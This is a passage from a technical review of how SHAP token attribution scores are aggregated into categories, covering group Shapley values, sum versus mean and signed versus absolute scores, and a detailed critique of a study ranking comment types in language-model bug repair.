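Group values also depend on how the researcher divides the tokens into categories. If we split the two-word comment in the first worked case into two categories of one word each, all three categories get 1/3, and the comment's total returns to 2/3. Grouping removes the effect of the number of tokens in a category but not the effect of the number of categories. A study that divides comments into eight types and leaves code as a single category would have this problem.

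### When token sums equal group values

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) subtracts one of the two Shapley scores from the other and finds that most of the terms cancel. Terms whose tokens all belong to one category cancel because both scores count them in full. Terms for two tokens in different categories cancel because both scores give half to each category. Only terms that involve at least three tokens and more than one category can leave a difference.

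In the formulas above, even a large term adds nothing to the difference between a category's summed token scores and its score as a group if the term's tokens are divided equally among the categories it touches, say two in the comment and two in the name. The difference comes from uneven splits, such as the four to one in the reversed ranking. The paper's suggestion to use this difference as a measure of higher-order interaction between groups therefore needs some care. A large difference does prove that such interactions exist, but a small one could mean that they are evenly split or that positive and negative terms have cancelled out.

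Zheng and colleagues explain the mismatch differently, attributing it to every term that contains some but not all of a category's tokens. This is correct for the category score they propose, which counts only terms that contain the entire category. But that score is zero if even one of the category's tokens never affects the output, such as an irrelevant comma in a comment. The method therefore suits short phrases better than the broad categories that researchers usually compare.

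Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that token sums and group values coincide under two conditions:

- The model is additive across categories: its output is a sum of separate functions, each of which uses the inputs of only one category.
- The categories are statistically independent in the data.

Both scores then equal the difference the category makes on its own. The removal effect equals it too, because no term involves two categories.

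The second condition is needed because Jullum and colleagues use the conditional expectation, which brings correlations in the data into the value function. Suppose three inputs, two in H and one in P, are always equal in the data, and the model outputs the value of P. Knowing any one input reveals the others, so this is another "any one token enough" case. Summing the token scores gives H two thirds of the credit and the group values give it half, although the model never uses H. If a fixed mask replaces missing tokens, as in the SHAP library's default for text, the categories don't have to be independent, and it is enough that the value function has no terms that involve more than one category.

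The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so Jullum and colleagues ran simulations to measure how much the two scores differ when the conditions fail. They used ten normally distributed inputs, with correlations from 0 to 0.9, and divided them into either three groups (of four, four and two inputs) or five groups of two. For each of 100 test cases, they computed both scores and averaged the absolute difference over the groups.

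With a linear model, the gap grew as the correlation between inputs increased, even when the model had no interactions. It was larger for the three bigger groups than for the five pairs. Adding products of inputs from different groups did not widen it, which fits the algebra, since each product involves only two inputs. A further experiment kept the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small as long as the groups were only weakly correlated with each other, so dependence between groups drives the gap.

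In a non-linear model with interactions between pairs of inputs from different groups, they report a large gap even when all the inputs are independent. Exact scores cannot produce this gap, because each interaction involves only two inputs, and such terms cancel however non-linear they are. The gap may come from estimation error, because they approximated every expectation with 1,000 random draws and the interactions include squared inputs, which make such averages noisy. The simulations are therefore good evidence that correlation separates the two scores under the conditional expectation, but not that pairwise interactions do.

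### The same information in different pieces

Token sums can also change when the same information is divided differently. For example, the total for "spending" fell from 0.3 to 0.2 when the tokeniser split the word in two. With whole words as players, its group value is 0.3 whether or not the tokeniser splits it.

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) studies this problem in credit scoring. Its model predicts the risk of default from income, the number of payments under three months late, and the number over three months late. A lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number over three months late. Both versions contain the same information, so the model can be rewritten to use the second version without changing any customer's prediction.

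For a customer with 40 payments over three months late and none under, the first version gives the late payments a summed score of about 1/2. The short-delay count is zero and contributes nothing, so the long-delay count and income each get about 1/2. In the second version, the long-delay count and the total count of late payments are both 40. Either count or the income is now enough to push the output close to 1, so the two counts together get about 2/3. Part of this increase comes from impossible combinations, such as 40 long delays with a total of zero late payments. The group Shapley value is about 1/2 in both versions, because it only uses inputs in which the late-payment record is entirely present or absent. Chen and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any reversible re-encoding within a group.

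They also show that a summed score can fall when the risk factor behind it gets worse. In their example, two late-payment measures raise the predicted risk and a third input lowers it. Raising the first measure from 2 to 4 lowers the late payments' summed score from 1.33 to 1.17, while their group value stays at 1.00.

The third input causes this. At first, it cancels out either late-payment measure if the other is absent, so its score is −1/3. After the increase, it can no longer cancel out the first measure, and its score shrinks to −1/6. The scores must add up to the predicted risk for the full input, which is close to 1 before and after, so the combined score of the two late-payment measures falls by about 1/6. Chen and colleagues call the result absurd. It follows correctly from SHAP's definition, but the lender has no reason to care what would happen if half of the late-payment record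 went missing.

### How much error is unavoidable?

One might hope that some other way of scoring tokens would avoid these problems. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove limits that apply to every possible set of per-feature scores, whatever method produced them. They define the deletion error for a set of tokens S as

| (drop in output when S is removed) − (sum of the scores in S) |

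and add it up over all 2ᵈ subsets of an input with *d* tokens. The insertion error is the same comparison for adding S to an empty input.

For deletion, You et al. give the example of a model that needs every token, like the first worked case. Removing any one token loses the whole output, and so does removing any two. Each token would therefore need a score of 1, but the scores in each pair would also need to add up to 1, which is impossible. You et al. express the smallest possible total error as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. They solved it for 2 to 20 features and found that the minimum error grows almost exactly exponentially. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this growth continues beyond 20 features.

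For this particular model, a short argument settles the question. All the tokens play the same role, so equal scores do at least as well as any others. For an even number of tokens, the best equal score is 2/*d*, and the total error is then

C(d, d/2) − 1

C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the tokens. The minimum is 1 for two tokens, 251 for ten and 184,755 for 20, and it grows exponentially with the number of tokens.

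The total error grows exponentially because the number of subsets does, from 4 with two tokens to more than a million with 20. The average error per subset falls over the same range, from 0.25 to 0.18, though that is still substantial for an output of 1.

The all-tokens-needed model is easy to score for insertion, because scores of zero are right for every subset except the full input, so You and colleagues use a model with two overlapping terms. They divide the tokens into three equal blocks. The output gains 1 if the first and second blocks are complete, and another 1 if the second and third are. Here too they computed lower bounds for up to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve to them, and left the general claim as a conjecture. The curve fitted less closely this time.

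In this case the total error is an even worse guide to the size of the problem. With 18 tokens, a score of zero for every token gives a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, an average of 0.0005. Yet the model's output for the full input is 2, and these scores account for none of it. The average is small because nearly all subsets are fragments on which the model outputs zero. A researcher comparing categories needs the scores to be right for the few subsets that are whole categories, and these bounds don't directly limit the error there.

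You et al. also prove that the error disappears if scores are assigned to the right groups of tokens. For the model with two overlapping terms, one group contains the first and second blocks, the other contains the second and third, and each gets a score of 1. When tokens are added, a group's score counts only if all its tokens are present. When tokens are removed, the group loses its score if any of its tokens is missing. Both errors are then zero for every subset. More generally, a model whose output is a sum of *m* such terms needs at most *m* groups.

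These groups are the sets T in the interaction formula, and their scores are the terms a_T. They can overlap, and the model's behaviour determines them. In the reversed ranking, the matching groups are the name alone, with a score of 0.2, and all five tokens together, with 0.6. Scoring "comment" and "name" as units instead still gives the comment 0.30, although removing it lowers the output by 0.60. So the theorem is a good argument for scoring tokens together when they act together, but it doesn't justify categories that a researcher has taken from a taxonomy.

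### When sums are safe

Token sums are safe for every purpose if no interaction crosses the boundary between categories. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use a small model that shows how much depends on the boundaries:

f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

Suppose a model outputs x₁ + 2x₂x₃, all three inputs are 1, and a missing input counts as 0. SHAP gives each input a score of 1, although removing x₂ or x₃ lowers the output by 2 and removing x₁ lowers it by only 1. If x₂ and x₃ form one category and x₁ another, the token scores sum to 2 and 1. These sums equal both the group values (the SHAP scores when each category is treated as a single input) and the drops in output when each category is removed. If x₁ and x₂ form a category instead, the sums are 2 for that pair and 1 for x₃. They still equal the group values, because the interaction involves only two inputs, but removing the pair lowers the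 output by 3 and removing x₃ lowers it by 2.

Sivill and Flach therefore propose choosing the groups based on the model's interactions. This gives exact scores, but in a language model almost any token can affect how the model processes any other, so the result could easily be one group that contains the whole text.

When interactions cross category boundaries and all the crossing terms are positive, the sum of token scores is lower than the effect of removing the category, because the sum includes only a fraction of terms that removal counts in full. Negative crossing terms, which are typical of redundancy, can make the sum too high, as with a comment that only repeats the method's name.

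There is some evidence that the effects of sensible categories can be nearly additive. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) compared unrestricted models of tabular data with models that allowed interactions only within groups of variables. In the two examples where the groups reflected the variables' meaning, one of which had 124 variables in 13 groups, the restriction reduced accuracy very little. This shows that a model that is additive across groups can do well on such data, but an unrestricted model trained on the same data may still use interactions between groups.

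Summing token scores is less likely to work well for code comments. A comment such as "notifies nearby devices" helps to repair a bug only in combination with code that fails to notify them. The output of a model that uses comments well to fix bugs must therefore depend on interactions between comments and code. These interactions are likely to involve many tokens, split unevenly between the two.

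A researcher can test for crossing interactions without token scores by comparing how much the model's output rises when a category is added to an empty text with how much it falls when the category is removed from the full text. If no interactions cross the boundary, the two numbers are equal. In the reversed ranking, they are 0 and 0.6 for the comment, which rules out additivity. Equal numbers are weaker evidence that no interactions cross the boundary, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out. The test takes two model runs per category, plus one on the full text and one on the empty text, and also gives the removal effect.

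## Which choices in adding up scores can change the ranking?

Two researchers can get opposite rankings from the same token scores, even if every score is right and tokens in different categories don't interact. This can happen if one adds up the scores in each category and the other averages them, or if one keeps the minus signs and the other uses absolute values.

### Sum or mean

Suppose a comment has 20 tokens that score 0.01 each, and a method name has 5 tokens that score 0.03 each. The comment ranks first by sum (0.20 against 0.15), but the name ranks first by mean (0.03 against 0.01). The sum is more useful for deciding whether to strip all the comments, because it covers the whole category. The mean suits someone who has to shorten a prompt and wants to know which tokens to keep.

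*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) computes both from the same Shapley values. It studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, with video frames and words as the players. The table shows its results for VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions from the EgoSchema data set, with up to 180 frames per video. Both sets of shares use absolute scores.

| Part of the input | Share by sum | Share by mean | Accuracy lost when masked |
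|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Question | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Answer options | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The video ranks above the question when scores are summed but below it when they are averaged. Masking gives the same ranking as the sum here, which makes sense because it removes a whole part of the input at once. But the two rankings differed for the same model on a set of 60 questions about kitchen videos. The video's summed share was 0.36 and the question's was about 0.21, yet masking the video lowered accuracy slightly less than masking the question did (0.05 against 0.07). That difference is about one question, so it is weak evidence either way.

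Pollard and Wray added the mean because a part with many features can have a large total even when each value is small. This is a good reason to distrust the sum if the small values are noise. But 180 frames that each contribute a little may still be indispensable together.

### When frequent categories win

Counting has the same problem as summing. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeQ, a tool that counts explanatory tokens instead of adding up SHAP scores. For each token the model writes, CodeQ starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the input token that most raises the written token's probability, until the model predicts that token again. It then sorts the chosen input tokens into syntax categories and counts them.

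Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to a model with 110 million parameters that completes Python functions. These are some of the results for prompts that contained a function's first line and part of its body, averaged over 30 runs:

| Category | Explanatory tokens | Median strength |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| Expressions | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
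| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| Exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

The CodeQ study concludes that the model relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic. Its counts don't support this conclusion. CodeQ selected 140 times as many punctuation tokens as loop tokens, but Python code also contains far more punctuation than loop keywords. The study would need to compare the share of available loop tokens that CodeQ selected with the share of available punctuation tokens it selected.

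Exceptions rank first by median strength, and loops rank above punctuation. That ranking is not reliable either, because the figure for exceptions is based on about 43 tokens per run, and the count varied widely between runs. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent. The text gives "structural" tokens about 1.19 million, which puts them first by a large margin, while the table gives them 69,100, which puts them behind errors, expressions and identifiers.

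Khati and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, fell by about half when they grouped tokens into categories. They take this as evidence that the categories capture real structure in the model's reasoning, but merging items into groups can never raise entropy, and random groups would usually lower it too.

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes how both summing and averaging can distort the ranking of single words in text classification. Summing noisy scores can rank a word like "the" highly just because it appears so often. Dividing the sum by the number of occurrences creates the opposite bias, because a word that appeared once and happened to matter gets the highest possible score.

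Their solution compares the occurrences of a word that an explanation method flags as influential with those it doesn't flag:

score = (1/α) × share of flagged occurrences − (1/α − 1) × share of unflagged occurrences

Here α is the assumed probability that a flag is correct. Suppose α = 0.5 and "the" makes up 4% of flagged occurrences and 6% of unflagged ones. Its score is 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. If "Christmas" makes up 2% of flagged occurrences and 0.1% of unflagged ones, it scores 0.039 and ranks higher, although the method flagged it half as often. In one example with spam reviews, deleting the words selected by this approach lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting those selected by sums or averages. The same correction would suit CodeQ's counts.

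### Signed or absolute scores

Suppose three categories score +0.50, −0.45 and +0.10, a total of 0.15. Researchers often scale scores to a total of 1 so that they can compare inputs, and the result depends on what they do with the minus sign:

| Treatment before scaling | Category A (+0.50) | Category B (−0.45) | Category C (+0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 3.33 | −3.00 | 0.67 |
| Take absolute values | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
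| Set negative scores to zero | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |

Category B ranks last when the scores keep their signs and a close second when they don't. With signs, the scaled scores are no longer ordinary shares, since A has more than three times the whole. They grow without limit as the total approaches zero. If B scored −0.65, the total would be −0.05 and the scaled scores would be −10, 13 and −2, so B would rank first even though it lowers the output most.

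Signed sums measure a category's net effect, so positive and negative token scores can cancel out. A comment with one token at +0.3 and another at −0.3 has a signed sum of 0 and an absolute sum of 0.6. The 0 correctly describes the comment's net contribution, but it doesn't mean the model ignores the comment.

The same cancellation can happen across inputs if a category raises the output in some and lowers it in others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which traces influence between components inside a model, therefore computes both signed and absolute influence.

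The ranking can also depend on whether we take absolute values before or after adding up the scores. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to add up SHAP scores by topic. One takes the absolute value of each word's score, then adds up the words in a topic. The other adds up the signed scores within each text, then takes the absolute value of the topic's total. The comment above gets 0.6 under the first procedure and 0 under the second. Only the signed totals in the second procedure satisfy efficiency within a single text.

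Summing absolute values also stops noise from cancelling out. Suppose a 100-token comment is irrelevant, but estimation error gives each token a random score with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The signed scores will usually add up to between −0.2 and 0.2. The absolute scores average about 0.008, so they add up to about 0.8, which is more than the 0.25 for a five-token name with real scores of 0.05 each. Noise grows in proportion to a category's length in an absolute sum, but only with the square root of the length in a signed sum. Ranking by the mean absolute score would put the name first here, but the irrelevant comment would still score above zero.

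Running SHAP with more samples reduces noise in the scores, but even exact scores can credit patterns that a model picked up by chance in training. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes how uninformative variables can get credit in overall SHAP rankings for models of tabular data. One correction shrinks the scores from training data when they disagree with scores from held-out data.

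Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence that a category lowers the output. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) does this before adding up the scores for each object in a picture, and reports better results than with methods that keep negative scores. But its aim was to predict where people look, so this result is a poor reason to use the same rule for measuring what a model relies on.

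A researcher can use different summaries for different purposes. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a language model's uncertainty, ranks tokens by magnitude and uses signed sums only to check that the scores account for the output.

### What shares hide

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measure how much a model relies on text and how much on an image:

text share = sum of |text scores| ÷ (sum of |text scores| + sum of |image scores|)

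The image share is 1 minus the text share. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for speech recognition from sound and video, and *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) uses it for models that answer questions about music. Both treat a share of 0.5 as balanced.

Shares can't show whether the whole group matters, because they would stay the same if every score in the group fell to a tenth of its size. This is a particular risk when researchers scale scores twice. To compare types of comment, Vitale and colleagues first scale all the scores to a total of 1, then scale the comment scores alone to a total of 1. A type with 40% of the comment score has 20% of the full score if comments hold 50% of it, but only 0.4% if they hold 1%. Readers therefore also need the comments' share of the full score, which Vitale and colleagues report.

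Shares must also add up to 1, so one category's share can rise just because another's has fallen. Pollard and Wray added wrong answer options to their multiple-choice questions. As the number of options grew, the answers' share by mean fell and the shares of the video and the question rose. Masking gives a more mixed picture for VideoLLaMA3:

| Data set | Part masked | Accuracy lost, original options | Accuracy lost, 10 more options |
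|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | Video | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| EgoSchema | Question | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| LVBench (long videos) | Video | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| LVBench (long videos) | Question | 0.08 | 0.18 |

On each data set, only one of the two parts became more important by this measure. Part of the rise in the shares may come from averaging, since many weak answer options lower the average score of an answer word.

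The balance point of 0.5 also depends on length. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by cutting images into more or fewer patches to match the length of the text. With code, a researcher can't make a comment and a method name equally long without changing the input.

Finally, a ranking can reverse depending on whether we convert scores to shares before or after combining texts. Suppose category A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.16 in one text, while A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.09 in another. A's shares are 80% and 10%, an average of 45%, so B ranks first with 55%. If we add up the raw scores first, A has 0.65 of 0.90, or 72%, and ranks first. Averaging the shares weights every text equally, even one where the input hardly affects the output. Parcalabescu and Frank justify averaging shares over a data set by the additivity of Shapley values, but additivity holds for the signed scores, not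 for ratios of absolute scores.

### Averaging over cases

Averaging scores over all cases can give a low rank to a category that matters a lot in only a few of them. If comments add 0.60 to the probability of the right repair in 5 bugs out of 100 and nothing in the others, their average score is 0.03. A category that adds 0.04 in every case ranks higher, though it may never decide whether a repair succeeds.

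*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model of mortality risk, based on health records from 14,407 people, in which some medical measurements had low average importance but were extremely important for a few individuals. The paper recommends plotting every person's score as a dot, which shows how common an effect is separately from how large it is. For a category of code tokens, the equivalent is to show the distribution of its scores over all inputs and to state whether inputs without that category count as zeros or are left out of the average.

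Some studies explain only the outputs the model got right. Vitale and colleagues ran SHAP only on repairs that exactly matched the reference, which were 1,141 of 11,637 test cases for one model and 1,486 for the other. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts substance use disorders from health records, also uses only correct predictions, and it excludes tokens whose average scores have opposite signs in patients with and without the disorder.

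Selecting only successful repairs changes which cases the ranking describes, although there is a reason to do it, since the explanation of a wrong output may be of little interest. Suppose a comment scores 0.30 in the 10% of repairs that succeed and 0.02 in the rest, while the method name scores 0.10 in all of them. The comment ranks first among the successes, but its average over all cases is 0.048, less than half the name's. If two models succeed on different bugs, their rankings may differ partly because the bugs do.

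Parcalabescu and Frank argue for explaining outputs whether or not they are correct, since a model can use the image and still get the answer wrong. Pollard and Wray instead score each part's effect on the correct answer, even when the model chose a different one. A bug-fixing study could do the same by scoring the tokens of the reference repair.

### Labels, word pieces and positions

Adding up scores by category requires deciding which category each token belongs to. CodeQ uses both syntax labels and parts of speech. Its table lists 69,300 identifiers and 68,200 nouns, and the similar counts suggest that many tokens are in both categories. Khati and colleagues acknowledge that other categories could have changed the results.

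Havaldar and colleagues avoid double counting by splitting a word's score equally among the categories it belongs to. This doesn't help if one category contains another. In one experiment they used LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. Every anxiety word in LIWC is also a negative-emotion word, and every negative-emotion word is also an emotion word. For a model that detects fear, emotion scored 0.172, negative emotion 0.161 and anxiety 0.102. Under the splitting rule, a broader category can never score below a narrower one inside it, so this order results from how the dictionary nests its categories and isn't evidence about the model.

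Word pieces raise the question of sum or mean again at a lower level. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code*, compared six language models with 27 programmers on summarising Java methods. They used SHAP for the models and eye tracking for the people. For each of 68 methods, they processed the SHAP scores in four steps:

1. They added up each input token's absolute scores over all the words of the summary.
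2. They averaged these over the pieces of each syntax-tree token, a unit such as a name, an operator or a quoted string.
3. They scaled the results to a total of 1.
4. They added them up within 18 categories.

The averaging in the second step favours short units. If a tokeniser splits `notifyDataSetChanged` into four pieces that score 0.05 each, the name gets 0.05 and ranks below `queue`, a single piece with 0.08. Havaldar and colleagues instead add up the scores of a word's pieces, which would give the name 0.20 and put it first. Averaging stops a name from gaining credit only because the tokeniser split it, but it also discards credit if every piece contributes something. Masking whole words avoids the choice between adding and averaging, and *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that for word-based speech tasks it was much more reliable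 than combining finer scores.

Li and colleagues knew that frequent categories would receive more of the total score, so they reported the relative difference between the models' score and the programmers' score for each category. Frequency affects both scores, so much of its influence cancels. But categories with low scores can show large relative differences. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is a 100% difference, while a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 is only 33%. A category can therefore have a large difference without being important to either the models or the programmers.

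They also left out brackets and semicolons, whereas CodeQ counts punctuation. Either choice is reasonable, but leaving tokens out before scaling raises every other category's share.

Label words and fixed positions are harder to correct for afterwards. In Vitale and colleagues' inputs, each comment starts with a label such as "what:", and the comment types always come in the same order. A type's score could therefore reflect its content, its label or its position in the input.

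With GradientExplainer, position can affect the scores directly, because the method compares each token with the background token in the same position. If the background texts come from the same data, they all start with the same label, so that label always scores zero. Later labels fall at different positions in different texts, so they can get nonzero scores. To separate the effect of content from that of position, researchers would have to shuffle the order of the comments in both the training and test data, because a model trained on one fixed order might respond badly to any other.

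### What a paper has to report

A reader can interpret a category ranking only if the paper gives:

- the formula that leads from token scores to category scores, with the steps in order, including where it takes absolute values and where it scales
- the number of tokens in each category, and both the sum and the mean
- the totals before scaling, in the units of the model's output
- the spread of each category's score over the inputs, and how often the category is present
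- which outputs the scores explain, and how many cases the study left out
- the rules for assigning tokens to categories, including labels, punctuation, word pieces and tokens that fit twice, and whether the order of the categories varies

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) specifies some of these choices in a few lines. It uses absolute scores, sums rather than averages them over the answer, combines word pieces into words, and excludes the prompt's own tokens.

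A category's share of the tokens also gives a baseline for its share of the total absolute score. If we shuffled the absolute scores at random among an input's tokens, the two shares would be equal on average. A comment with 40% of the tokens and 35% of the score therefore has a lower share than its length alone would predict, even if it ranks first.

Researchers should also repeat the ranking with the main alternatives. Li and colleagues tested one, keeping the signs, and report similar results. If a category stays first by sum and by mean, with and without signs, and over all cases as well as over the successes alone, its place doesn't depend on those choices. If it doesn't, researchers have to say which question they are using the ranking to answer.

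## What did the study of comment types in bug fixing show?

Vitale and colleagues found that comments can double or triple the number of bugs that a small language model repairs. They also used SHAP to rank five types of comment, and comments on how a method works came first. A controlled experiment supports the first finding, but the ranking depends on summed token scores, and the researchers tested only one of the five types by removing it.

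### The experiment

Researchers who train bug fixers usually strip out the comments first, a habit from the days when networks could handle only short, simplified code. To find out what this costs, Vitale and colleagues went back to a collection of GitHub changes from 2011 to 2017 with descriptions such as "fix bug", which Tufano and colleagues had assembled. They kept changes that affected a single Java method, removed duplicates and methods of more than 512 tokens, and ended up with 116,372 pairs of a buggy method and its repaired version. (The paper then reports dropping another 6,273 pairs, but its training, validation and test sets still add up to 116,372. Its percentages fit a test set of 11,637 pairs, so 116,372 is probably the number left after that step.)

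Only about a fifth of the methods had comments, and many of those were useless. One just complained that the method was wrong. The researchers deleted them all and had GPT-3.5 write five one-sentence comments for every method, always in this order:

- what: what the method does
- why: the reason it exists
- how: how it is implemented
- usage: how or when to call it
- property: conditions that hold before or after it runs

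GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the fixed code, because comments on the buggy code would have described the bug as if it were intended. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 400 comments and judged that 93% matched their type. The median accuracy rating was 4 out of 5.

The experiment used two models, CodeT5+ with 220 million parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion. The researchers trained one copy of each model with comments and another without, then tested every copy on the same bugs both with and without comments. The table shows exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference repair.

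| Model | Comments in training | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | no | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | no | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |

Comments helped in every case, but much more when the model had also been trained with them. In models trained with comments, removing the comments at test time cut exact match by 72% for CodeT5+ and 60% for DeepSeek-Coder.

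The table suggests that removing comments hurts mainly because the model loses the information in them, and only slightly because a model trained with comments has never seen a bare method. On bare methods, the copies trained with comments scored only 0.48 percentage points below the copies trained without them, for both models. The total loss from removing comments was about 7 points for CodeT5+ and 7.7 for DeepSeek-Coder.

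Exact match is a strict measure, as the researchers acknowledge, because it counts a correct repair as a failure if it differs at all from the reference. It may also favour some types of comment. If there are two good ways to repair a method, a comment on how the fixed version works can point the model to the one in the reference, which raises exact match without improving the repair.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, a much larger model, without further training. Its exact match rose from 6.11% to 8.63% with comments, so the benefit isn't limited to very small models. They did not use SHAP on GPT-4.1.

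### Did the comments give away the repair?

In normal use, nobody has the fixed code when the model starts work, so Vitale and colleagues repeated the test with comments that GPT-3.5 wrote from the buggy code. With these comments, the benefit disappeared. The copy of CodeT5+ trained with comments scored 2.67%, compared with 2.78% with no comments and 9.80% with comments written from the fixed code. DeepSeek-Coder showed a similar pattern.

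The large gain therefore depends on information from the fixed version. Some of this information is legitimate, because a developer could have described what the method is supposed to do before anyone noticed the bug. But GPT-3.5 could also describe the repair itself. A "what" comment for the Java method that empties a queue might state that the method notifies nearby devices. A "how" comment written from the fixed code might state that it adds each item to the adapter, clears the queue and then calls `notifyDataSetChanged`. The model could then copy the missing call from the comment and would barely have to find the bug.

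"How" comments are the most likely to leak the repair in this way, because they describe the implementation. If they often do, ranking them first could be right for this experiment but wrong for ordinary software, where existing comments don't describe a future repair. The paper does not report how often each type of comment mentions something that appears only in the fixed code. Its data are public, so researchers could count the comments that contain a name found in the repair but not in the buggy method.

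The test with comments from buggy code can't show how much of the gain came from leaks, because those comments lack the correct description of what the method should do as well as the repair. They also match the buggy code, whereas the model had learned from comments that conflicted with the buggy code.

### How SHAP ranked the comments

For the ranking, Vitale and colleagues used only the exact matches from the copies trained with comments, 1,141 for CodeT5+ and 1,486 for DeepSeek-Coder. They used GradientExplainer to score each input token's influence on each output token, and ignored the influence of earlier output tokens. They then scaled the scores to total 1 and summed them by group, first comparing comments with code and then comparing only the five comment types.

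Code outscored comments in nearly every case, with fewer than 100 exceptions. For CodeT5+ the two were close, while DeepSeek-Coder's scores favoured code more clearly. The comment types ranked as follows:

| Place | CodeT5+ | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | how | how |
| Middle | why, usage and property, all similar | why and what |
| Lowest | what | usage and property |

The paper suggests that "how" comments ranked first because they describe details that the bug violates. It also suggests that "what" comments scored low for CodeT5+ because the method's name already conveys the same information, and that they scored higher for DeepSeek-Coder because the two models were pre-trained differently.

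These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and a different ranking would have been just as easy to explain. The paper's example of an indispensable comment, about notifying nearby devices, describes *what* the method does, and that type of comment came last for CodeT5+.

### How code can outscore comments that most repairs need

It seems odd that code almost always outscored comments when removing the comments cost CodeT5+ most of its successes. The contrast is even sharper for the individual repairs that SHAP explained. The paper reports an odds ratio of 6.86 for CodeT5+ with and without comments. In a paired test like this one, the odds ratio is normally the number of bugs repaired only with comments, divided by the number repaired only without them. Combined with the totals, it gives approximately these numbers:

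| CodeT5+, trained with comments | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Repaired only with comments | 957 |
| Repaired only without comments | 139 |
| Repaired either way | 184 |

So about 84% of the 1,141 repairs that SHAP explained fail if the comments are missing. The same calculation gives about 67% for DeepSeek-Coder.

Both results can be right because SHAP scores are averaged over the whole output, which mostly repeats the buggy method, while a single wrong token can prevent an exact match. Suppose a repair has 70 tokens, 64 of them copied from the buggy code and 6 belonging to a new call. If comments get 10% of the score for each copied token and 90% for each new one, their average share is only 17%. But if the model gets the six new tokens wrong without the comments, the output is no longer an exact match.

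The model also needs the code. With only the comments, it would probably have failed almost every time, because five sentences rarely determine a method's exact code. But the shares have to add up to 1, so a smaller share for comments doesn't mean they help only a little.

The paper says that the two analyses support each other, because comments get a substantial share of the score and also improve accuracy. Both analyses indicate that the models use comments, but the share alone would not have shown that most of these repairs depend on them.

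### What else could put "how" first

Adding up word scores favours longer comments, and the paper doesn't report the length of each type. GPT-3.5's instructions asked for one sentence per type and included two worked examples, in which the "how" comments have 15 and 23 words, more than the "why", "usage" and "property" comments next to them. In one set of generated comments printed in the paper, for a method that saves an answer, the "how" comment has 20 words, "why" 14, "usage" 12 and "what" 4. If every word had the same score, "how" would score five times as much as "what".

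Three examples are too few to establish the average lengths, but they match the top and bottom of the CodeT5+ ranking. They match DeepSeek-Coder's ranking less well, because "what" ranked above "usage" there.

The researchers put the comments before both the buggy and the fixed method, so a model trained on these pairs learns to copy the comments before writing the repair. They report scoring the input for each token the model generates, but don't mention leaving out the copied comments. If those were included, an input comment's score also counts how much it helped the model copy that comment, which has nothing to do with fixing the bug.

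This could matter a lot. Suppose a model copies 80 comment tokens and writes 100 code tokens, and all the credit for each output token goes to the matching part of the input. Comments would then get 44% of the score and code 56%. If 30 of the 80 comment tokens were in the "how" comment and 8 were in the "what" comment, "how" would get 38% of the comment score and "what" 10%. These scores are similar to those of CodeT5+, even though the hypothetical model only repeats the comments. The accuracy results show that CodeT5+ does more than repeat them, but not which type of comment it uses most.

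DeepSeek-Coder's three highest-scoring types, "how", "why" and "what", are also the first three in the input. That could be a coincidence, and for CodeT5+ the first type scores lowest. The researchers didn't shuffle the comments to check whether position affects the scores.

The paper doesn't say whether it kept the signs of the scores or used absolute values. It follows the procedure of Liu and colleagues, but that doesn't settle the question, because they used two software libraries, Captum and Ecco, whose documentation describes different gradient scores. The gradient formula in Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* can give negative scores, while the related score that Alammar (2021) describes in *Ecco* takes the length of a vector and so can't be negative.

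The scaling is also unclear. According to the text, the scores add up to 1, but the axes in Vitale and colleagues' figure reach 50 for comments and code and 17.5 for the comment types. Perhaps they scaled the scores for each output token separately and then added them up over the whole output, which would give long outputs larger totals than short ones. The paper gives no numerical averages or medians, so it is hard to say how far ahead "how" was.

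It also doesn't say which background texts GradientExplainer used or how many random draws it took.

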